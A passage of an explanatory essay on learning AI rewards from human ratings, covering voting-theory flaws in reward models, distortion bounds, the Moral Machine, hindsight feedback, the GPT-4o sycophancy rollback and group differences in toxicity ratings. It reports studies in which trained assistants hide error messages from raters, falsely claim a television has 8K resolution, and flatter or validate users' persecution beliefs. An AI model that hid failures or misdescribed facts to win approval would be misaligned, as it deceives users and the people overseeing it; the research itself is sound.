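Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking matches average welfare if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options, apart from some unusual distributions. The route example breaks this condition, because people differ far more about the faster route than about small variations in braking. The Borda count averages how highly an option ranks within each person's own preferences, so an option at the bottom of someone's list counts the same whether it would ruin her life or she mildly dislikes it. They give the example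 of a college-advice chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about a grant for poor students. Training on their answers would remove information that the poorer students badly need.

### When the score contradicts every rater

The Borda result assumes the model can score each option separately. A real reward model has to score behaviour nobody has rated, so it uses a formula that ties the scores together, such as the weighted sum of driving features, and this can produce a stranger failure.

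In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested models that learn to score AI outputs from human preferences against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank A above B if every rater prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model's formula can express that ranking, the model must produce it. Ge and colleagues proved that fitting a weighted sum of features by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, can violate both requirements. Their proof assumes fixed features, complete rankings from every rater, and raters whose own preferences also follow weighted sums. It does not establish how often violations occur. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy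 (2026) found an incorrect value in the proof but say that the result holds once it is corrected.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with a single rater and a limit on the total size of the weights. In driving terms, she gives the pedestrian's gap a weight of 1 and progress a weight of 0.1. The data contain three paths:

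| Path | Progress | Gap | Her own score | Score if only progress counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

A single rater prefers path C to path B. But path A differs from both by a large amount of progress, so the model reduces its loss most by putting nearly all its limited weight on progress. It then ranks B above C, contradicting the only rater. With several raters, the weights don't need an explicit limit, because disagreements between raters penalise large weights and have a similar effect.

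A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. They could guarantee Pareto optimality for weighted sums in an idealised dataset, where the compared options differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount, but majority consistency could still fail. Traffic data don't meet these conditions, since ordinary driving contains many variations in speed and few near-misses.

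Developers could replace the fitting procedure. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that meets both requirements, but it needs raters' rankings, and developers can't minimise it as a loss in the usual way. Nasipuri and colleagues instead added a penalty for each unanimous or majority preference that the model gets wrong, which reduced violations by 16% compared with the standard method on one real dataset. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites Xiao and colleagues, who showed that the standard method does respect majorities if a single rater answers each comparison. They assumed, however, that the model can score every option freely.

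Even a reward model that met both requirements would respect unanimity only among its raters. If all 40 are passengers, they may unanimously prefer the close pass.

### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how badly a method can do by average welfare. They define distortion as

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy,

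taken in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may deliver only half of what was possible. Their analysis assumes that raters come from the population the system serves, that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The number β sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. The main bounds apply as the number of comparisons grows without limit.

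If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

once there are many options. Standard preference-based training can do worse. With no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, its distortion can reach roughly β when β is large, and never exceeds the square of the expression above.

| β | Chance of choosing correctly when utilities differ by 1 | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for standard training |
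|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because people who waver when two options are close give some information about how large the difference is. Someone who always picks the option she prefers gives the same answer whether she cares a little or a lot.

In the route example, with values rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, each passenger gains 0.05 from the faster route and the pedestrian loses 1. With β at 5, passengers would choose the faster route only 56% of the time, and it would win 50.7% of all comparisons instead of 90%. With β at 4, it would win fewer than half. But a passenger who can see that one route saves a minute may choose it every time, however little she cares about a minute. Her consistency then reflects how easy the comparison is, but under the Bradley-Terry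 model it counts as strong feeling.

The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point can make the distortion of standard training worse. Gölz and colleagues found cases with this penalty where the distortion grows exponentially with β. In their example, most comparisons involve an option that the trained policy can hardly ever choose. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of the other two options wrong, which the policy must then choose between.

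An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the penalty. Instead of using a reward model, it looks for a policy whose outputs people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other permitted policy. When preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, it can mix several options. It would still choose the faster route in the 9-to-1 example, because it uses the same comparisons.

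Collecting richer data could help more than a better formula for combining ratings. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and their proportions. This requires the developer to record which answers came from the same person. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

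### The Moral Machine

A very large pool of raters can still be unrepresentative. The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should kill. Each session had 13 dilemmas, in which the car could stay on course or swerve. The groups at risk varied in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

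Visitors chose to take part, and among those who gave their details, most were men, university-educated and in their twenties or thirties. A larger sample would reduce sampling error but would not correct this bias. If 5% of the public belong to some group and are a tenth as likely as others to visit, they will make up about 0.5% of visitors, whether the site attracts ten thousand people or ten million.

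In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used these data to build a decision procedure. They fitted a separate set of weights to each person's choices, using about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, and then averaged the weights. For each new dilemma, the system picks the option that scores highest under the average weights. The researchers proved that, under their model, a broad class of voting rules, including the Borda count, would pick the same option. The proof supports their way of counting votes but doesn't address who voted. The voters were website visitors judging hypothetical crashes that would not affect them.

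Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the questions because visitors had to choose one group or the other and could not directly say that the car should treat people equally. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, most of their participants chose it for features such as sex and social status.

Awad and colleagues published a reply to the objection. Their design does allow some egalitarian answers, because someone who thinks sex is irrelevant can ignore it. If everyone did that, the measured effect of sex would be zero. But suppose 80% of people want equal treatment and choose at random, while 20% always save the younger person. The younger person is then saved in 60% of comparisons, and a system trained on those choices would favour the young even though most people wanted equal treatment. A "treat them equally" button, like the "tie"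 button that the Atari contractors had, would have distinguished the people who wanted equal treatment from those who preferred to save the young.

### What the remedies need to know

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each behaviour instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of rating preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25% of cases. When one of the new models judged each answer by the low end of its range, it preferred the harmful answer in 13%. It was almost as good as the standard model at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts (66% compared with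 68%).

Judging the faster route by the low end of its range would likewise give more weight to the pedestrian's objection. The range shows that someone disagrees, but not who she is or how much she stands to lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. If the pool of raters contains no pedestrians, the range will be narrow and the model will appear confident.

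A developer could instead learn what each group wants. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The developer must name the groups before training, know which groups each person belongs to during both training and use, and draw raters from the people the system will serve. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the developer needs about 20 times as many comparisons in total to reach the same precision as for the whole population.

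This method gives different people different answers, which a chatbot can do. But a self-driving car has to pass a pedestrian at a single distance, even if its passenger prefers one metre and the pedestrian prefers two. Separate models would represent that conflict accurately, but the developer would still have to resolve it.

Even for chatbots, personalising may add little. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues trained one model to adapt to each participant's earlier ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. Participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the personalised model only another 1.5 points higher, so most of the benefit came from training on a diverse pool. Both trained models also flattered people more than the untrained ones did, and participants tended to reward them for it.

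Reweighting is the simplest remedy. If wheelchair users are 5% of the raters but 25% of the people a manoeuvre affects, the developer can count their answers more heavily. In a pool of 40, that would mean giving two people a quarter of the total weight. The pool would then be only as informative as about 22 equally weighted raters, and the result would depend heavily on which two wheelchair users it included. Reweighting would not be possible if the pool included no wheelchair users.

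Weighting answers by head count wouldn't change the result in the route example, where the pedestrian is already one person in ten. Her answer would need weight in proportion to her stake. Counting it 20 times would cut the faster route's share from 90% to 9 / 29, or 31%, and reverse the ranking. To choose that weight, the developer would have to find out how much she stands to lose, and her answers to the comparisons don't include that.

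## How answers change with reflection and with known consequences

A rater's answer about a manoeuvre also depends on when she gives it. Her answer at a glance may differ from her answer after several minutes' thought, or after seeing how the drive ended, even if her values stay the same. Developers mostly collect answers given at a glance because they cost less to collect.

### What the rater can't see

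More time wouldn't have helped the people who rated the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, because the flat picture gave them too little information about depth. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate how far away the hand was. The fix was simple, but someone first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding the object.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does when nobody notices. In their model, a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares options by their expected value under that belief:

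apparent value of what she sees = Σ B(s) × G(s).

The sum runs over every course of events s that she thinks could have produced what she saw. B(s) is the probability she gives to s, and G(s) is what s would really be worth to her. The standard reward model treats her answers as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues proved that, given unlimited comparisons, training aims at the policy with the highest average apparent value, which is the one that looks best to the rater on average. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to her.

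Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can switch off error messages. If an installation then fails, the log is blank, as it would be if the assistant had never tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time and that success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure −7 because it takes longer to find, and no attempt 0. When the log is blank, a trusting rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an installation failed.

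| What the assistant does | True average value | As it looks to the trusting rater | As it looks to a rater who always assumes a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors showing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | −0.5 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.4 | −7 |

The 2.3 comes from 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (0.2 × −7). Hiding errors is the worst of the three actions, but it looks by far the best to the trusting rater, so training will teach it. A little more suspicion wouldn't solve the problem, because with these numbers honest logging would look better to her only if she thought a blank log conceals a failure more than 71% of the time.

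Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy leads the rater to overestimate its results more than the best policy does, and it appears more valuable. The term doesn't imply that the assistant intends anything. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating its results. Their example is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan what comes next. Their main theorem is that if the learned policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy isn't the one that looks best, the learned policy must show at least one of these faults.

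Both could easily occur in driving. If clips show only the road ahead, a rater who sees a car cut in front of a cyclist may assume the cyclist was fine, and training would then not discourage the manoeuvre. Overjustification might appear as excessive caution. A car that detects a pedestrian early and moves over slightly can look on screen as if it hasn't detected her. Hard braking is a more obvious reaction, so raters may reward a needless stop that startles a cyclist behind the car.

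A developer could try to correct for what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases where they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Even when a developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly, her comparisons can leave some of her preferences unknown. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show whether she would value the two differently. A reward model could fit all her answers and still give a very high score to hiding errors. In practice, a developer would also have to estimate raters' beliefs, which differ from person to person.

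In practice, a rater may have all the relevant information and still need time to work out what it means. The theory leaves this out because it also assumes that she has settled values and reasons well from what she sees. Under those assumptions, all her mistakes come from missing information, and a second camera angle or a complete log would be enough to correct them.

### Thinking for longer

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected fast and slow answers from the same people to the same questions. In one task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They couldn't look anything up. They had 15 seconds to give a probability, another 60 to revise it, and a further 180 to reach a final answer. In the other task, they judged whether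 statements by American politicians and journalists were true. They could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people gave over 25,000 answers.

Slow answers were more accurate on average, though by less than the researchers had hoped. People often began at 50% and became more confident either way as they thought. Those who were confident from the start were less likely to change their estimates.

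This suggests that a developer with a limited budget should spend it on the clips where raters are unsure of their quick answers. The robot hand example shows why a developer shouldn't rely on that completely, since a rater who doesn't know that anything is missing can quickly and confidently give a wrong answer.

Evans and colleagues also tested whether software could predict a person's slow answer after training mostly on fast ones. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave. In the estimation task, predicting 50% every time gave an error of 0.138. The best method reduced this to 0.098 when the training data included all the slow answers. When only about 3% of the training examples had slow answers, the lowest error was 0.112, which is still roughly two-thirds of the improvement over predicting 50%. Training on a few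 slow answers and many fast ones might therefore be reasonable.

They also found that correct answers were a poor guide to people's considered views. A program that was given the correct answers and predicted that everyone would choose them with full confidence had an error of 0.216, much worse than guessing 50%. People were often still unsure or mistaken after four minutes' thought. A developer has to decide whether to predict what people would conclude or to find out what is true.

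Evans and colleagues acknowledge that fast and slow answers in this dataset were too similar, and that they found it hard to distinguish real differences between people from noise. The questions also had known answers, which is how the researchers could tell that extra time helped. Nobody can check in the same way whether a car should leave a pedestrian one metre or two, so extra time might change a rater's answer, but nobody could show that the new answer was better. The researchers also tried a more personal task, asking other researchers how useful various machine-learning papers were for their own work, but they got too few answers to use.

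Interviews give some idea of how people reflect on a question with no agreed correct answer. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose between pairs of patients and explained their choices. Two of the three pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' study of repeated choices.

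Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were giving reasons. Two reversed their view on whether having dependants should matter when the interviewer asked them to explain it. Another had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then found while comparing two patients that they did, because they seemed to indicate quality of life. Six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgements, and some of these six said that more information about the patients might change their answers.

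These participants explained why they had changed their minds, rather than just choosing a different answer the second time. The one who reconsidered working hours had thought of something relevant they had first overlooked, which is a better reason to trust the second view than the fact that it came later.

Participants' explanations also revealed rules that a reward model might not capture. One participant cared whether someone had dependants but not how many, because losing a parent seemed an enormous loss whether there was one child or two. A model that adds points for each dependant would misrepresent this person's view, however many choices it was trained on.

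Twenty interviews are too few to show how often reflection changes people's views. The study had no comparison group that thought for the same time without explaining their answers, and being asked "why?" can make people doubt an answer they had good grounds for. It also had no later follow-up with the four participants to see whether their new views had lasted.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

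A customer who thinks carefully about a chatbot's advice on televisions may still not discover that it was false until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that collecting ratings at the end of the conversation therefore gives chatbots a bad incentive, because the customer has to guess how the advice will turn out and the chatbot's own words influence that guess. The chatbot can earn a high rating just as well by raising the customer's expectations as by giving better advice.

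They tested this with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the customer has one firm requirement and chooses among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The researchers scored each outcome as follows:

- buying nothing scores 0
- buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1
- buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

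In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The description of a third, at $1,010, didn't specify the resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, and buying the $1,860 set scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome recommended the $1,438 set.

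The training feedback came from a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than from people. The model simulated both the customer and the rater, and also generated the outcomes. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer rated the service before finding out whether the product was suitable. With partial hindsight, the customer first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. With full hindsight, which the researchers call oracle hindsight, the customer first received all the outcome information.

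In one of the main experiments, immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true score of −0.71. On average, the customers would have done better to buy nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true score was 0.18. With full hindsight, the two matched.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate for this to work. The model that generates them ignores the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by making bigger claims. When the researchers simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's underlying model, the true score was 0.12, a little lower than with the large model but still well above the score with immediate feedback.

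Partial hindsight can still leave people unaware of a better option. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two machines had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine and called it the only suitable one. A customer who buys it will find that the racks adjust and may be satisfied, because nothing about the purchase reveals the cheaper machine. A passenger judging a route has the same difficulty, since she sees how her own trip went but not how the alternative would have gone.

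Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 100 people each. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
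|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for preference-based reward learning. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the researchers found no significant correlation between how satisfied people were at first and how well they had actually done.

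The study is limited because the purchases were imaginary, the researchers assigned the requirements, and most participants finished in about five minutes. To check the simulated rater, the researchers compared its preferences with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched all ten. That is encouraging, but it would still happen about one time in twenty if the true rate of agreement were only 74%. Agreement with majorities also doesn't show that the simulated rater could stand in for people who disagree with them.

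Shopping also suits hindsight unusually well. The requirement was clear beforehand, and the outcome settled whether the product met it. With rare accidents, the outcome of a single drive can be a bad guide. In an invented example, passing pedestrians closely saves a few seconds but injures someone once in 10,000 passes. Raters compare a close pass with a wide one after seeing how both ended. If they judge only by results, they will prefer the close pass 9,999 times, and a Bradley-Terry model that scores the manoeuvre itself will give it a lead of

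ln(9,999 / 1) = 9.2.

The 9-to-1 majority for the faster route gave a lead of only 2.2. In this case, showing raters what happened makes the dangerous manoeuvre look safer than it is. They would judge better if they knew the injury rate, which they cannot learn from a single drive.

Liang and colleagues do have a theoretical result in favour of hindsight. If raters see N steps beyond the conversation, the missing future can change the difference in value between two options by at most

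γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when raters see nothing further, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. So a longer view brings the answers closer to those of someone who sees everything that follows. The result takes the person's preferences as fixed throughout, which is reasonable for a customer who wants 8K resolution. It is less safe for someone whom the outcome might change.

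### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

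OpenAI named several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback probably made the shift larger because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. In a shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

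Tests before release looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests was designed to detect sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured approval through signals such as thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, so it was poorly suited to revealing that a model had become too good at winning approval.

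This case is more persuasive than an imaginary shopping trip because it involved a real product with hundreds of millions of users. But the evidence about cause is weaker, because several changes arrived at once and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also did not report asking the users who had clicked thumbs-up whether they still approved a week later. The later judgement came from the company, based on early usage, user feedback and its own written principles for the model's behaviour.

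Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. The last change lets a few people who have examined a model closely overrule many who have clicked on its replies. That would have been an improvement in April 2025 if the testers had recognised what was wrong, but several of them were more worried about tone and style.

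Later research suggests that the problem wasn't confined to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In one typical pattern, Claude writes complete romantic messages that the user seems to send unchanged. In another, it confirms a user's belief that relatives or government agencies are persecuting them. Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

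The team also examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risks were rare, and the most common type appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had already acted against their own values. Some people expressed regret about messages Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings and the regrets come from different samples, so they don't show the same people changing their minds. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may want to hand decisions over, and a person could still want that after careful thought.

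A better reward model didn't reliably solve the problem. Anthropic's model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, still sometimes scored the riskier reply higher on a set of artificial prompts. The thumbs-up also came only from the user, even when the conversation was about someone else, such as a partner whom the chatbot had called toxic.

### When the later judgement is worse

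The evidence so far favours later answers, but people's judgement can also get worse after the event. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A rater who has watched a child run into the road may blame a car travelling at a sensible speed. The same rater might have approved of a car going too fast if the child had stayed on the pavement.

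In Liang and colleagues' study, lower ratings after the outcome were mostly fair, because the chatbot had accurate information about the products' features and misdescribed them. But if a chatbot honestly said that a product had a 70% chance of suiting a customer, and it turned out not to, a low rating would punish good advice for bad luck. A developer could measure this effect by showing different groups of raters the same decision with different outcomes. If the ratings change with the outcome, raters are judging luck, because the decision is equally good in every version.

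People affected by a bad outcome may be in a poor state to judge it. Rawls set aside judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, and a pedestrian whom a car has just missed is likely to be both. Her fear is evidence of how the manoeuvre affected her, but it is less useful for judging whether the car should have done something else. A developer who asks her only once will get an answer that mixes the effect on her with her judgement of the car's choice.

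People can also use time to reflect to make excuses for a choice. For example, someone who has bought the wrong television may decide that resolution never mattered much. The choice-blindness experiment showed that fluent reasons don't prove a view is settled, which makes the kidney interviews harder to interpret. Four participants revised a view when they gave their reasons, but the other 16 may have kept their views because those views were sound or because they were defending what they had already said.

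The hardest cases are those in which the outcome changes the person judging it. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot endorsed, and had acted on them. Someone in that position may approve of the conversation more strongly a month later than on the day. The researchers point out that harm may have occurred even when users express no regret, since they may never realise what happened or never return to say so. A developer who replaced immediate ratings with ratings collected a month later would still reward the chatbot for deceptions that users had not recognised.

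A later answer therefore deserves more weight only if the person is better placed to judge than before. The customer who learns that the television lacks 8K resolution is better placed, because he had said beforehand that it mattered. The same is true of someone who notices a consideration they had overlooked and, on reflection, accepts it. An answer deserves no extra weight for being given later if the person was tired, frightened or misled at the time. This standard won't settle every case. A man who becomes a father may start to care more about how cars pass pushchairs. He might not have accepted fatherhood beforehand as a reason to change his mind, but few people would call his new view a distortion.

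People also adapt to bad conditions by expecting less. After a year of cars passing close to her, a pedestrian may say she no longer minds. She may have learned that the cars are reliable, or she may have given up hoping for more room. Researchers surveying people along the road could ask her which it is, but they would miss anyone who was frightened enough by the cars to stop walking there.

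## How well outsiders predict the judgement of those affected

A developer who doesn't survey the people along the road has to rely on raters to judge for them. According to Coyne, raters' answers can be evidence of what a community thinks if the raters are a representative sample of it or are good at detecting its views. A rater who has never used a wheelchair can't be part of a sample of wheelchair users, so she would have to be good at detecting their views.

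Researchers can test how well outsiders predict the judgement of those affected by asking both groups the same question. Many of these comparisons concern online abuse, because researchers can easily show the same text to members of the group it targets and to outsiders.

### Ratings of abusive language

Websites use software to screen comments for toxicity, which usually means rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. The software learns from people's ratings. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of American raters judge the same 25,500 comments on news stories. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. The researchers chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people. Five raters from each pool judged every comment.

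The pools hardly differed on overall toxicity. Control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than LGBTQ raters' and not significantly different from African American raters'. The gap was wider for threats, where control raters' odds were 18% lower than LGBTQ raters' and 29% lower than African American raters'. On insults, control raters were slightly less severe than LGBTQ raters and slightly more severe than African American raters.

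The pools disagreed more about particular comments than these small averages suggest. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity score differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the share was almost the same for the LGBTQ pool. The differences went in both directions. All five control raters objected to a sarcastic remark that a suspect wasn't "brown enough" to count as a terrorist, but none of the African American raters did. Another commenter pointed out that a news story hadn't mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters found this comment toxic, and no control rater did. Four of the five control raters objected to a comment by someone who feared for the gay members of their family, possibly because they reacted to the subject without noticing that the writer was sympathetic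 to gay people.

With five raters per pool, some large gaps between pools will arise by chance. If two pools had identical views and a comment split both evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", which are two points apart on the scale, their average ratings would differ by a point or more 11% of the time. For about one such comment in 500, everyone in one pool would choose "toxic" and everyone in the other "not toxic". Most comments were less divisive than that, so chance is unlikely to explain all the disagreement. Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned identity, compared with about half of those with no gap. This is consistent with a difference in experience, but comments about identity might also divide any two pools more. A second control pool would have shown how much disagreement to expect by chance.

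The researchers then trained a model on each pool's ratings and tested all three on HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors. The chance that a model scored a hateful case above a harmless one was 79% for the model trained on LGBTQ ratings, 75% for the control model and 71% for the model trained on African American ratings. On comments from the original news dataset, the model trained on African American ratings did best and the one trained on LGBTQ ratings did worst. Training on group members' ratings therefore didn't always improve results. But other people had decided the correct answers for these tests, so a model could score lower because it agreed with the group whose ratings it was trained on.

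### Disabled people and ableist comments

A gap in one direction is clearer in ratings of ableist comments, which demean disabled people. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected ratings of 200 social media comments from 130 disabled Americans, 60 non-disabled Americans and four language models. The researchers had classed 175 of the comments as ableist.

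| Rater | Average toxicity of ableist comments (out of 10) | Average toxicity of other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 2.97 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 1.92 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 2.53 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 3.06 |

Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did, but the two groups rated the other comments almost the same, so the non-disabled raters weren't more lenient overall. If a website removed every comment that scored above 6.5, it would remove the average ableist comment if disabled people did the rating but keep it if non-disabled people did. Adding more non-disabled raters wouldn't close the gap, because their bias is consistent.

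Some of the gap may come from how the researchers chose the comments. They searched for posts in which disabled people had called something offensive or ableist, which favours comments that disabled people dislike. Each comment also received only about three ratings from non-disabled raters. The disabled raters were closer than the others to the position of the people affected, but they had many different disabilities, so someone judging a remark about blindness was often not blind.

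The models were especially likely to underrate the toxicity of remarks that sound kind. Disabled people gave an average toxicity score of 9.67 to a comment that autism is a gift because it makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The models also made the opposite mistake. One comment explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people scored it 1.33 for ableism, but Claude gave it 6.6, apparently because it contained the slur.

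Llama's average score for the ableist comments was close to disabled people's, but its scores for individual comments had a correlation of only 0.48 with theirs, so it was much less reliable at identifying which comments were worst. A developer testing any model can miss most of the disagreement by comparing only averages. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

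This also limits how far a developer could correct outsiders' ratings. Adding a point to every score from non-disabled raters would fix the average for ableist comments but make harmless comments look worse than disabled people think they are. The developer would have to add the point only to ableist comments, and would need disabled people's help to identify them. In Goyal and colleagues' data, where the disagreements went in both directions, adding or subtracting a fixed amount would achieve almost nothing.

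*Disability Across Cultures* (2025) extended the comparison to two countries. Disabled people in India rated the comments' toxicity at 7.13 on average, while disabled people in the United States rated it at 6.55. That gap is more than half the size of the one between disabled and non-disabled Americans in the earlier study. When comments weren't openly hostile, the Americans noticed how a remark reduced people to a stereotype, while the Indians paid more attention to the speaker's intent and often saw a sincere attempt to encourage. Compared with disabled raters, Western language models tended to overestimate harm, and models built for Indian languages often underestimated it. A developer who recruits disabled Americans to speak for disabled people everywhere is still relying on outsiders, although they are probably better placed than most to judge.

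### Guessing what another group would say

In these studies, outsiders gave their own reactions. They might do better if asked to predict someone else's. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked 753 American Democrats, Republicans and Independents to rate YouTube comments on cable news videos. The raters said how offensive they found each comment and how offensive they thought people from each of the other two groups would find it. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six from each group.

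The researchers compared the groups' verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

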